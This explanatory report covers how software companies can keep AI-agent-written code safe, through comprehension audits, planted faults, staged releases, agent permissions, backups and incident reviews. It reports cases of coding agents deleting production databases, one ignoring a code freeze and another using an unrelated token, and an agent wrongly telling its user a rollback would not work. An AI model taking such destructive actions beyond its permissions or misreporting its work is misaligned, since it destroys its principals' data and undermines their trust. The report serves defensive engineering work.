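Bodkin and colleagues propose a more demanding check called a comprehension audit. They designed it for AI companies where agents do much of the research and staff understanding is already slipping. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

An auditor from outside the team chooses a piece of work, which may consist of hundreds of changes, and studies its code and history without telling the people responsible. Those people then get short notice of a meeting, perhaps 90 minutes long, that resembles an oral exam. They have to explain the design, how the code behaves, how it can fail and why they made the main decisions. They may use AI tools to find and display parts of the work, but not to analyze it or produce answers. They also have to disclose anything they learned only after finishing the work.

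No single person needs to know everything, but for each important question somebody must have an adequate answer. The team can pass, pass on condition that it fills certain gaps, or fail. If it fails, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until the team can explain it. The result shouldn't affect anyone's performance review, because that would give people a reason to hide what they don't know.

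A smaller company could ask these questions without adopting the full procedure. At the online shop, someone could ask the engineer who approved the delivery repair what a customer spending exactly €50 now pays for delivery, whether the €50 limit applies before or after a discount, and where else it appears in the code. An engineer who has examined the change should be able to answer within a few minutes.

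A company that audits randomly chosen work can calculate how likely the audits are to expose a problem. If a share *f* of all work would fail an audit, the chance that *n* audits include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance of finding a failure | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 |

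If nobody understands a quarter of the work, 17 audits will almost certainly find an example. With five people in each 90-minute meeting, the audits would take about 128 hours of staff time, plus the auditors' preparation. Finding a problem that affects 5% of the work takes more than five times as many audits, so a company concerned about rarer gaps in understanding should concentrate on code where a gap would be dangerous.

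Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tried comprehension audits at an AI company, and the best support for them is indirect. In experiments by Mosier and colleagues in 1996, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias, so the possibility of an audit might improve even reviews that are never audited. Shen and Tamkin found in randomized experiments in 2026 that developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well, which is a reason to doubt that directing an agent produces enough understanding by itself.

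A team could cram for an audit during the notice period, though keeping the notice short helps. An auditor under pressure from management might pass work that the company wants to release, and using independent auditors helps with that. A deeper limitation is that engineers can explain code without finding its faults. An engineer could describe the shop's delivery function perfectly, including that it charges for orders of exactly €50, and never notice that the shop had promised free delivery on those orders.

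### Planting faults to see who finds them

A company can plant faults to measure how well human reviewers catch them, as it can with scanners and AI reviewers. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands worked this way. For code review, a company can recreate faults from its own past incidents, putting each one in a current change with an ordinary description. If the aim is to measure human reviewers, the faults must get past the tests and the AI reviewer, or people may never see them.

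The company should decide beforehand what counts as finding a fault. For example, a reviewer who only asks for a clearer function name hasn't found the fault if the change has a broken permission check. As with AI reviewers, the company should also record how often human reviewers object to correct code.

Suppose the shop plants 20 faults over three months and its reviewers find 12. The estimated catch rate is 60%, but with another 20 faults of the same kind they might have found 10 or 14. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of catch rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. One common formula for it, the Wilson interval, is:

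(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of planted faults found (0.6), *n* is the number planted (20), and *z* is 1.96, the standard value for a 95% interval. The formula gives 0.584 ± 0.197, or about 39% to 78%. The shop can conclude that its reviewers miss a substantial share of such faults, but it can't tell whether they catch more than half. If they found 15 of 20 in the next three months, the improvement could easily be luck.

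| Found | Planted | Estimated catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 30 | 50 | 60% | 46% to 72% |
| 60 | 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| 120 | 200 | 60% | 53% to 67% |

These intervals account only for chance. If the same two engineers reviewed all 20 faults, the result would be weak evidence about the other reviewers. The result also applies only to the kinds of fault the company planted, and real faults may be harder to spot.

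The main drawback of planting faults is the time it takes. If creating, tracking and removing a fault takes two hours and reviewing it takes another half hour, 20 faults take 50 hours and 100 take 250. A small company could combine its results over a year. The exercise also reduces trust, because it deceives colleagues. The company should tell everyone that it plants faults, without saying where, and report results for teams instead of individuals. Knowing about the exercise may also make people read more carefully for as long as it continues.

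The safest way to keep planted faults away from customers is to alter only what the reviewer sees, as Anthropic did. The review tool would display a copy of the change with the fault added. The real change would then need a separate review, because the reviewer had read a different version.

Most companies would find it easier to submit the faulty code as a separate change that nobody can merge. An organizer keeps a list of these changes where neither reviewers nor coding agents can read it, and the merge system refuses everything on the list, however many approvals it has. It should refuse them only at the final step, since an earlier warning would reveal the exercise. Once the reviewer has decided, the organizer tells them about the fault and closes the change. The system should also close it automatically after a few days, in case the organizer is away.

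A planted fault can do harm even if its merge is blocked. Continuous integration runs a change's code before anyone approves it, so a planted fault must not be able to reach live data during those runs, and a planted password must never work. Another engineer or agent might also copy the fault into a different change. A daily search of the shared codebase for the text of each planted fault would help catch such copies.

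A company could also use planted faults to test which of the other remedies work. For example, it could give a random half of its reviewers an approved plan with each change and compare how many faults the two groups find. If plans raised the catch rate from 60% to 80%, the company would need about 80 planted faults in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. At two and a half hours per fault, the 160 faults would take 400 hours of work, which is feasible for a company with hundreds of engineers.

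## Releasing changes in stages and limiting what agents can touch

A company whose reviewers find 12 of every 20 serious faults merges the other eight. Releasing new code to a few customers first limits how many people those faults can affect, and restricting what agents can access limits what they can destroy by mistake. Both controls work even if nobody has noticed a fault in the code.

### A staged release in numbers

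Suppose the online shop's servers handle 10,000 requests a minute, each sent by a customer's browser or app to do something such as load a page or make a payment. The shop sends 1% of them to a new version for 30 minutes, so the new version handles 3,000. At the normal failure rate of 0.1%, about three of those would fail. If a fault raises the rate to 0.5%, about 15 would fail.

These are averages, so the shop has to choose a limit before it starts. Say it halts the release at eight failures or more. If failures are independent, the chance of exactly *k* failures when *λ* are expected is *λ*ᵏe^(−*λ*)/*k*!, which gives these results:

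| Failure rate of the new version | Expected failures | Chance of a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (normal) | 3 | 1% |
| 0.2% | 6 | 26% |
| 0.3% | 9 | 68% |
| 0.5% | 15 | 98% |

The version with the 0.5% failure rate would almost always trigger a halt, after about 12 extra failed requests. Releasing it to everyone would have produced about 1,200 extra failures in the same half hour. But a version that only doubles the failure rate would go undetected about three times in four. Catching it almost as reliably would take around 25,000 requests, or just over four hours at 1% of traffic. Real failures also cluster, because one customer may retry a broken payment six times. A company should therefore check its limit against past releases.

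If the first stage goes well, the shop might extend the change to 10% of customers, then half, then everyone. It should keep each customer on one version so that nobody switches halfway through checkout. It should also compare the two versions over the same period, since an outage at the payment provider would raise failures in both.

Staged releases are harder to manage when agents write a large volume of changes. A company that runs one release at a time, in three half-hour stages, can make 16 releases a day. If it merges 160 changes a day, each release contains about ten, and halting a release over one faulty change also delays about nine harmless ones. Overlapping releases would shorten the queue but make it harder to tell which one caused a failure. Daily caps like those in Meta's RADAR can keep the volume down.

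### Rolling back and switching off

In an automatic rollback, the release software returns customers to the old version as soon as failures pass a set limit. This can fail if the new version has already changed stored data. If the new version saves prices in cents and the old one reads them as euros, a €50 order becomes a €5,000 order after the rollback. Engineers can avoid this by first releasing a version that reads both formats, and only later one that writes the new format. A company can test its rollback process by occasionally rolling back a harmless release and timing it.

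A feature flag is a setting that controls whether a running program uses a particular piece of code. The shop could release a new discount calculator switched off, turn it on for 1% of customers, and turn it off again within seconds if it causes problems. This works only for code behind a flag. Flags also multiply the cases to test, since ten independent flags allow 1,024 combinations. Turning a flag on for everybody at once skips the stages, so changes to flags need stages too.

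### Faults that a failure count misses

Suppose a new version of a shop's software deletes the apartment number whenever a customer edits an address. Every request still succeeds, so the release passes each stage, and the shop learns of the problem weeks later when parcels come back. By then, rolling back the release can't recover the missing numbers.

The original delivery bug would also have passed, because a request that overcharges a customer by €4.90 doesn't fail. The shop could also monitor business figures, such as the share of orders with free delivery, but so few orders come to exactly €50 that the bug would barely change that share. Security flaws are no easier to detect, because a request that shows a stranger somebody else's order usually counts as successful too.

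Rare faults may not appear during a short stage. A fault that affects one request in 100,000 has about a 3% chance of occurring in the first 3,000 requests, but at full traffic it would occur every ten minutes. Longer stages help catch such faults, but not faults that need conditions that arise only months later.

### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

A fault of this last kind took down much of Microsoft's email service for almost 24 hours. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* dates the disruption from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a dormant Windows defect on the gateway servers that connect customers to the email service.

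Microsoft introduced the defect in July, in an update it had built for those servers. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the update had passed load tests and run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. The defect caused lock contention, in which a computer's processor cores wait for something that only one can use at a time. The problem gets worse with more cores, and the load tests had concentrated on weaker machines with fewer of them. The simulated traffic also didn't match real traffic, according to Bloomberg's *Bug Behind Microsoft Outage Lurked Undetected in Data Centres Since July* (2026).

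Reduced capacity from planned maintenance then coincided with peak North American use and traffic from the chat service Teams, which had moved to the same gateways. Microsoft considers that combination normal. According to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Microsoft's preliminary report five days earlier had instead attributed the lost capacity to an unrelated fault the day before. As each server froze, the system moved its traffic to healthy servers, which then froze too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding.

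Microsoft had all the controls described above, but they couldn't quickly undo a change that was months old. Charles Lamanna, the executive vice president who explained the outage publicly, listed rollback, feature flags and "flighting", Microsoft's term for staged release, among its controls. Going back to the version before July would probably also have removed many later changes. Engineers instead wrote an update that restored the faulty code's earlier behavior, and began installing it 15 hours into the outage. Restarted servers collapsed again under the waiting traffic, so engineers brought them back in batches.

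Reuters' *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026) reports that Microsoft said AI agents were not involved. The outage is evidence that a fault can remain in fully released code for months, whoever wrote it, but not that agents write worse code. Slower stages would not have caught this fault unless they had lasted until November. Tests on production-grade machines might have caught it, and better barriers between regions would have limited the damage. Microsoft now plans to divide traffic geographically and to add load shedding, in which overloaded servers refuse some requests so they can answer the rest.

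An earlier Microsoft outage is a better example of why releasing in stages matters. In 2014, the company sent a faulty patch to its Azure data centers worldwide and admitted that it had skipped its usual practice of releasing in incremental batches, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2014). The safeguards can also be faulty. In another outage, a software defect let a bad deployment bypass the checks meant to block it, according to a Microsoft statement in Magna5's *Microsoft 365 Outage*. A company can test for this by submitting a deliberately bad release to a test system and confirming that the checks stop it.

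Releasing changes in stages also delays fixes. In a memo that Reuters reviewed, a Microsoft executive wrote that one urgent fix had taken five to six days to reach every server. He wanted the most urgent security fixes to go from detection to safe worldwide deployment in an hour, which leaves room for at most two half-hour stages. The update that caused the outage was itself a fix, so even urgent fixes should go through stages. A company should prepare a faster set of stages for them and practise using it.

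Some companies freeze releases after a serious failure, much like Meta's holiday code freezes. Microsoft declared a "Code Red", which has a different purpose. The Columbia computer scientist Anish Agarwal says it freezes unrelated engineering projects so that all available teams can work on the priority (Castro, 2026, *Microsoft declared a "code red." Here's what that actually means*). A company may also freeze releases when it has used up its error budget, the amount of failure it tolerates over a period. Lamanna told colleagues that the component behind the outage had gone through roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures.

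Freezing releases in early November would not have prevented this outage, because a freeze keeps out new faults but does not remove existing ones. Agents can also keep writing code during a freeze. If the company then releases the whole backlog at once, it loses much of the safety it gained by waiting.

### What an agent's account can do

Staged release covers only changes that go through the release system. An agent with the password to the live database can delete every customer's orders with one command, and agents have deleted real companies' data.

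The first protection is to give each agent its own account. An agent that uses an engineer's login can do whatever that engineer can, and the records list the engineer as the author of the agent's changes, as happened at the startup in *Who Approved This?*. The shop's agent needs to read the codebase, submit changes and use a test database of invented customers. It doesn't need the production password, which the release system can hold. If it has to investigate a live problem, it can get temporary read-only access to a copy of the production data without personal details.

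The database and the cloud account should block the agent from deleting production data. An instruction not to delete anything is much weaker, because a model can misread or ignore it. Companies already restrict people and ordinary software this way. After a network change in January 2023 caused an outage of more than four hours, Microsoft blocked high-impact commands on its network devices, according to Petri's *Microsoft 365 Outage Caused by WAN Router IP Address Change, Says Microsoft*. Automated tools need such limits because they can repeat a mistake quickly. On 23 July 2026, a faulty maintenance process removed critical network routes in one of Microsoft's cloud regions and disrupted services for several hours, as W.Media's *Microsoft Azure outage* (2026) reports. Requiring a check after the process had removed a set number of routes might have contained the damage.

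These limits don't stop an agent from writing a change that deletes data. Once the shop merges that change, the release system runs it with full production permissions. The shop's list of code that always needs human review should therefore include changes that remove or rewrite stored data, as well as the files that define agents' permissions. The shop should also make a backup before running any change that deletes data.

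A company can check the limits on an agent by having an engineer log in with the agent's credentials and try to delete a dummy table in production and a dummy backup. Both attempts should fail. The engineer should repeat the test whenever permissions change.

Backups should be kept in an account that neither the agents nor the release system can reach, preferably on storage that prevents anyone from altering or deleting a copy before a set date. A live duplicate of the database can't replace backups, because it copies a deletion within seconds. The shop also has to keep backups for longer than a fault is likely to go unnoticed. If it discovers the missing apartment numbers after 100 days and has only 30 daily backups, every backup contains the damage. Keeping one copy a month for a year would solve that, though engineers would have to recover only the missing numbers, because restoring the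 whole database would erase all later orders. The only good way to prove that a backup works is to restore it to an empty machine, count the orders and time the process.

### AI use and failed releases

The best-known research on AI and release stability comes from DORA, a Google program that studies how organizations deliver software. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*. AI use was associated with faster delivery, a reversal of the previous year's finding, but it was still associated with greater instability, meaning more releases that fail or need unplanned repairs.

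According to the report's description, quoted in RedMonk (2025), the comparison estimates how two people's answers would differ if they had the same traits, environment and processes but one used AI more. This adjusts for differences that the survey measured, but it can't rule out others, such as deadline pressure that leads a team both to use more AI and to release more faults. The respondents also judged the stability of their own software delivery. DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that the report expresses effects in standard deviations, which show how a person compares with other respondents but can't be converted into a number of extra incidents.

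More alarming figures come from DORA's May 2026 report on the financial return from AI. According to *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), incidents per pull request rose by 242% and monthly incidents by nearly 60%. If both figures described the same set of changes, the number of changes must have fallen by more than half, because incidents per change rose 3.4-fold and total incidents only 1.6-fold. That can't be right if output was growing. The two figures probably come from different samples or methods, so combining them would be misleading.

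In the same report's financial model, the change failure rate (the share of releases that cause a failure) rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI. If the company also went from 100 releases a month to 150, its monthly failures would rise from five to nine.

Averages can hide large differences between companies. DX, which sells tools for measuring engineering work, reports that many organizations' change failure rates now swing by three percentage points in either direction around a 4% benchmark. It concludes that AI has amplified this volatility but did not create it. CircleCI, which sells continuous integration, analysed more than 28 million automated runs and, according to daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*, found that AI-generated code breaks more often and takes longer to fix. But many such runs test code before release, when a failure can mean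 that a check caught a problem.

Chen and Stratton, and He and colleagues, found no clear rise in revert rates or bug reports in the records they studied, which is less worrying than the survey results. Failures may well have increased at some companies, particularly in total number, but none of these sources gives a reliable estimate of how much of any increase AI caused.

### Moving more checks into production

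Harvey (2026), in *AI is an Amplifier*, argues that engineering leaders must get past bottlenecks like code review while making delivery more stable. Production is a good place to look for faults because it has the real hardware and traffic that Microsoft's labs lacked. A company can also add monitoring much faster than it can train reviewers. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify revised its monitoring and rollback capacity, as well as its tests, after AI more than doubled its monthly merged changes. Summarizing DORA's findings in *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there*, Sev (2026) describes frequent commits and reliable rollbacks as the safety net when AI-generated code breaks something.

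The objection is that the faults then affect customers. The shop's faulty release caused about 12 extra failed requests before the rollout stopped. If the shop makes 100 releases a month and 5% have a similar fault, customers will see about 60 extra failed requests a month. If agents triple the number of releases and the fault rate stays the same, that number rises to about 180, even if every rollback works.

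Reliable rollback may also make teams less careful. DORA found that organizations with good internal tools for building and releasing software performed better despite more instability. It suggests this is a form of risk compensation, in which people accept more failures because they can recover quickly and easily. Failures that are easy for the company to fix may still harm its customers.

A company can reduce this burden by releasing first to its own employees, then to customers who have volunteered. This catches many obvious faults, but neither group behaves quite like ordinary customers. Some harm also can't be reversed by a rollback. If a fault sends 12 customers' addresses to a stranger, rolling back the release doesn't restore their privacy. It's reasonable to look in production for faults that only make people reload a page. For code that handles payments, permissions or stored data,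 the company should check as much as it can before any customer gets the new version.

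## Responding when a change causes an incident

Even a careful company will eventually release a fault that causes an incident. It then has to stop the damage, restore the service and find out how the fault got past its checks.

The right response depends on what the AI did. Sometimes an agent writes faulty code, which the company merges and releases. In other cases an agent damages a live system by running a command, so there may be no change to review. Press reports often call both "AI outages", but better code review would help mainly with the faulty releases.

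Most of the well-documented cases involve an agent that damaged a live system. Sumner's list of regressions in Bun is a better source on code that failed after people accepted it than any of the press reports. David Loker of CodeRabbit told Fortune (2026) about a near miss in which an AI assistant produced code that looked valid but rested on wrong assumptions about the company's systems. Releasing it would have taken down the production database.

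Many large outages belong in neither group. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, points out that the AWS outage of October 2025 began when a race condition, a fault whose effect depends on which of two operations finishes first, erased the internet address of a widely used database service. The fault was in ordinary automation, and Hall warns that people who blame every outage on a language model will miss the real cause.

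### The Cost Explorer interruption

In mid-December 2025, some AWS customers in mainland China lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, the interruption lasted 13 hours and came after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which the newsletter Last Week in AWS describes as a teardown and replacement in CloudFormation, an AWS tool that builds servers and databases from a written description.

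Amazon disputes the cause in a reply published on 20 February 2026. It blames the interruption on user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It describes the event as brief and extremely limited, and says no customer asked about it.

Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorization by default but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Narrower permissions would have stopped either a person or an agent from deleting the environment, so Amazon is right to call the broad permissions a cause. But they don't explain why the agent deleted a whole environment, and an investigation should also cover that.

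Amazon employees said the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which is normally required. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. In its reply to the Financial Times report, Amazon didn't explain how engineers restored the service. The newspaper also reported a second incident involving an AI coding assistant. Amazon said the second incident didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service, and called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

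### Amazon's retail outages and the disputed rule

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. The worst lasted nearly six hours and left customers unable to check out or see prices. Amazon attributed it to an erroneous software deployment.

The Financial Times saw a briefing note for a meeting about the outages, which described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to the newspaper, senior vice-president Dave Treadwell also wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change. Roytburg adds that the reference to generative AI was removed before the meeting, and that Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

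Amazon replied on 11 March that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed its own systems for letting the engineer's error spread further than it should have. It updated its internal guidance and denied adding new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

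Some of this disagreement is about scope. Amazon's reply covers outages from a single week, while the note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. "AI-assisted" is also much broader than "AI-written", since it could include code an engineer typed entirely by hand after asking a chatbot what to do. The accounts of the sign-off rule do conflict, and outsiders can't tell which is right without the full note.

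A later NDTV report, citing Business Insider's account of internal documents, describes a different rule. During a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before deploying it. This could be consistent with Amazon's denial, because the rule applied to every change to those systems, not only changes made with AI.

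### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software for people who may not be programmers. He had spent nine days on it, according to a Fast Company extract in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, and had told the agent to freeze the code. The agent then deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

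The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and nothing in the system enforced it. The agent could also reach the production database while doing development work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this unacceptable in posts that NDTV (2025) reproduces. He promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem (a written analysis of the incident). Replit began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not edit.

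Lemkin got his data back, but the agent had told him a rollback wouldn't work. Replit's documentation said rollbacks covered database changes, according to The Stack (2025). Lemkin later told Fortune he should have challenged the agent. Anyone who loses data this way should check the hosting company's documentation and ask its staff before accepting an agent's word that the loss is permanent.

### The PocketOS deletion

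PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for trying out changes. The agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the production database.

The day after the incident, PocketOS founder Jer Crane described it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent had found an access token, a kind of password for software, in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The agent sent one command to Railway, the hosting company, which deleted the volume and its backups in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

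PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, confirms most of this. A customer who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion through its API, the interface that programs use, took effect immediately. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted, but Abdelwahab writes that narrower ones existed and that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious.

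Crane's account ends before the recovery. Railway had kept other copies, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Railway had restored the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway (2026) then announced that deletions through the API could also be undone for 48 hours, and it delayed the deletion of backups.

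Crane had asked for a confirmation step that an agent can't complete alone, such as approval by text message. Railway's delay doesn't require anyone to judge each deletion correctly at the time, but it protects only customers who notice within two days. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but the owner of an archive that staff open once a month could easily miss the deadline.

### What the outage surveys count

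These four cases can't show how common such incidents are. Several surveys report that most companies have had one, but companies that sell remedies paid for all of these surveys.

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey by Undo, which sells debugging tools. New Relic, which sells monitoring software, published the full results of its own survey in *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026), and Help Net Security covered the survey in *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code*. Qodo, a code-review vendor, paid for a third survey and published it as *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* (2026).

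| Sponsor | Who answered | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo | 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies | 81% | an incident or outage "linked" to AI coding tools within six months |
| New Relic | 200 US managers and executives who help choose software | 82% | any listed problem with AI-generated code within six months, including compliance |
| Qodo | 500 US engineers and engineering leaders | 89% | at least one "AI-related" production incident |

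In each survey, the respondents decided for themselves whether AI was responsible. An engineer who had traced an outage to a line written by an agent would count it, and so might an executive who had heard that a team was using Copilot when its service went down. New Relic's report describes its 82% as the share with at least one production failure, but the figure also includes compliance problems, which about 30% of respondents reported and which may not interrupt any service.

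Whether a company has had at least one incident also depends heavily on its size. Suppose each team has a 1% chance of causing an AI-related incident in six months. A company with ten such teams has about a 10% chance of at least one incident, and a company with 200 has about an 87% chance, even though each team is equally reliable. This could explain some of Qodo's finding that 40% of the largest companies had suffered a complete outage caused by AI-generated code, compared with 25% overall. Qodo instead points to automatic checks that can block a merge, which a smaller share of the largest companies have.

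New Relic also found that 94% of respondents rated AI-generated code above human-written code in review, while 78% reported more production incidents over the past year. Total incidents can rise even as the code improves if the number of changes grows fast enough, so these findings are not necessarily the contradiction New Relic calls them.

Help Net Security credits New Relic with the finding that AI-generated code causes nearly twice as many critical runtime issues as human-written code. New Relic's report gives the figure as 1.7 times and links to CodeRabbit's study of pull requests rather than a survey. That study counted issues in proposed changes, not failures in running software.

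Another widely repeated number comes from Lightrun, which sells tools for debugging live software. *AI code still needs production debugging, report finds* (Knowles, 2026) reports that 43% of AI-generated code needed manual debugging in production, according to Lightrun's poll of 200 engineering leaders. Dynatrace (2026) gives the same percentage for code changes, citing a VentureBeat survey. If 43% of changes at the company He and colleagues studied needed debugging in production, each developer would have to debug about 19 changes there every month. The leaders may have been using "debugging" very loosely.

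Undo's and Qodo's results are good evidence that engineering leaders believe AI-related incidents are common. They can't show whether AI-written code fails more often than human-written code, because they don't compare failures per change. A company that labels agent-written changes and traces incidents to them can make that comparison itself.

### The response, step by step

Suppose an agent at the online shop writes code that resends a payment if the payment provider doesn't answer within ten seconds. One evening the provider completes the payments but takes 12 seconds to answer, so the shop's software sends them again and charges 400 customers twice.

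The on-call engineer stops the damage by rolling back the release or switching the feature off. If an agent is damaging a live system, the engineer should end its session and cancel its credentials, because an instruction to stop works only if the agent obeys. The agent should not attempt the repair. Abdelwahab argues that people who realize they have made a mistake stop and ask for help, while agents tend to keep going and can make things worse. He gives no data for this, but cutting off access has little downside. If data is missing, the engineer should also contact the hosting company immediately and stop anything that might overwrite the remaining copies.

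**Someone should copy the agent's records before restoring anything.** Investigators need the original request, the standing instructions, the model's name and version, the files the agent read, and every command it ran with the result. They also need to know which credentials it used and what a person approved. The rollback described in Replit's documentation also covers the AI conversation, so it could remove evidence along with the damage.

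The command log is much better evidence than the agent's later explanation. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent why, and it listed rules it had broken. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", according to Tom's Hardware. A model generates such explanations after the event, in response to a question that often implies guilt, and they may not describe what produced the action. Investigators can use them to decide what to look for in the log.

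**The on-call engineer should find someone who understands the code.** At the shop, this might be the engineer who asked for the change, the person who approved it, or someone who maintains the payment system. The company should name this person before release. If nobody can explain the code, the on-call engineer should roll back the change and leave the diagnosis for later.

Investigators should list the checks that the change passed. For each one, they should ask whether it ran, what it examined and why it missed the fault.

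| Check | What happened at the shop | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The imitation payment provider always answered at once | Make it answer late in some tests |
| AI reviewer | It asked what would happen after a slow reply, and the author dismissed the comment | Require a written reason for dismissing comments on payment code |
| Risk sorting | The file wasn't on the list of payment code | Add it, and look for similar omissions |
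| Human approval | The change skipped it | None, once the list is correct |
| Staged release | The second payment counted as a success | Alert when one order has two charges |

The company doesn't need to make all of these repairs. Correcting the list and adding the alert would have stopped or limited the damage even if the other checks had failed. If an agent caused the damage by running a command, most of the rows would be marked "did not apply", and the investigation should concentrate on the agent's permissions, the confirmation steps and the backups.

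After an incident, the shop should search for the same fault elsewhere, because an agent that wrote the payment code may have used the same pattern for refunds and gift cards. It should also list other changes that came from the same instructions. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support site, another customer reported losing a volume on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to Railway's website. If Railway had treated that report as a fault in its product, it might have added the delay for API deletions in time to help PocketOS.

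The shop should add a test that simulates a payment provider charging the customer but responding late, then checks that the customer was charged only once. An engineer should first run it on the faulty version to confirm that it fails. If an agent writes the test, someone should make sure it checks the number of charges and not just whether the order went through.

The company should follow the same steps for near misses such as the one at CodeRabbit. Amazon uses a process it calls Correction of Error to review incidents, whether or not customers noticed them, and it reviewed the Cost Explorer interruption this way.

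### Diagnosing code that nobody wrote

Diagnosing an incident mostly means guessing what could cause the symptoms and checking each guess. An engineer who wrote a shop's payment code might remember choosing a ten-second limit and wondering what would happen if the payment provider was slow, and could check the right line within minutes. When an agent wrote the code, no employee has that memory, so the on-call engineer has to work out both what the code does and what it was supposed to do.

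Engineers responding to an incident may often have to debug code their team doesn't fully understand. Managers surveyed by Undo estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before their teams fully understood it, and that their engineers spent 16.9 hours a week debugging, compared with 9.8 producing code. Mark Williamson, Undo's chief technology officer, argues that engineers who maintain a large piece of generated code may never learn it in as much detail as someone who had written it. His explanation is plausible, although he has a product to sell and the survey gives no earlier figures for comparison.

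Even before coding agents, on-call engineers had to repair code written by colleagues who were asleep or had left the company. An agent can leave a better record than a person, because its log may show which files it read and which alternatives it considered. A company loses that advantage if it deletes the logs when the session ends. The approved plan and the reviewer's questions also help, particularly if they record assumptions such as "the provider always replies within ten seconds".

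### Whether agents speed up diagnosis

An agent can search logs and recent changes much faster than a person, so it could shorten diagnosis even for code that nobody knows well. The published evidence is weak. A New Relic report (2026) found that customers who used its AI features had 27% fewer unnecessary alerts and were twice as successful at grouping related ones. This could save an engineer time, but neither figure measures how long it takes to find a cause. Customers who turn on these features may also run their systems better in other ways.

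Other vendors' surveys are less encouraging. In Undo's survey, 93% of leaders said that an AI hallucination (a false statement presented as fact) had led to an incorrect diagnosis at least once, though this doesn't show how often diagnoses are wrong. Lightrun found that 88% of companies needed two or three manual redeployments to confirm that an AI-generated fix worked in production.

Whether an agent helps overall depends on how often it is right. Suppose a correct diagnosis saves 40 minutes, but a wrong one has the team investigating the wrong cause for an hour. The agent then has to be right more than 60% of the time to save time on average. If it had to give evidence that an engineer could check in five minutes, wrong answers would waste much less time.

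A company can test how well an agent finds the cause of an incident by using past incidents whose causes are known. It would give the agent the logs and code as they stood when the first alert arrived, without any later notes, and record whether the agent found the cause and how long it took. During live incidents, the agent should have read-only access. The engineer should also be wary of the documents the agent relies on, since an engineer at Amazon got inaccurate advice from an AI tool that had drawn on an old wiki.

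### Whether senior sign-off can last

After a bad outage, requiring a senior engineer to approve every AI-assisted change is an understandable response. Senior engineers are more likely to know how a change could affect other systems, and the rule can take effect the same day. However, the rule is hard to sustain once agents write most of the code.

A team of 50 engineers might have ten senior ones. If the other 40 each submit 44 changes a month and 90% involve AI, as at the company He and colleagues studied, the senior engineers have 1,584 AI-assisted changes to approve, or about 158 each. At 15 minutes per change, approvals take each of them about 40 hours a month, a quarter of their working time. If output doubles again, approvals will take half their time. They would probably start to skim well before then, for the same reasons other reviewers do.

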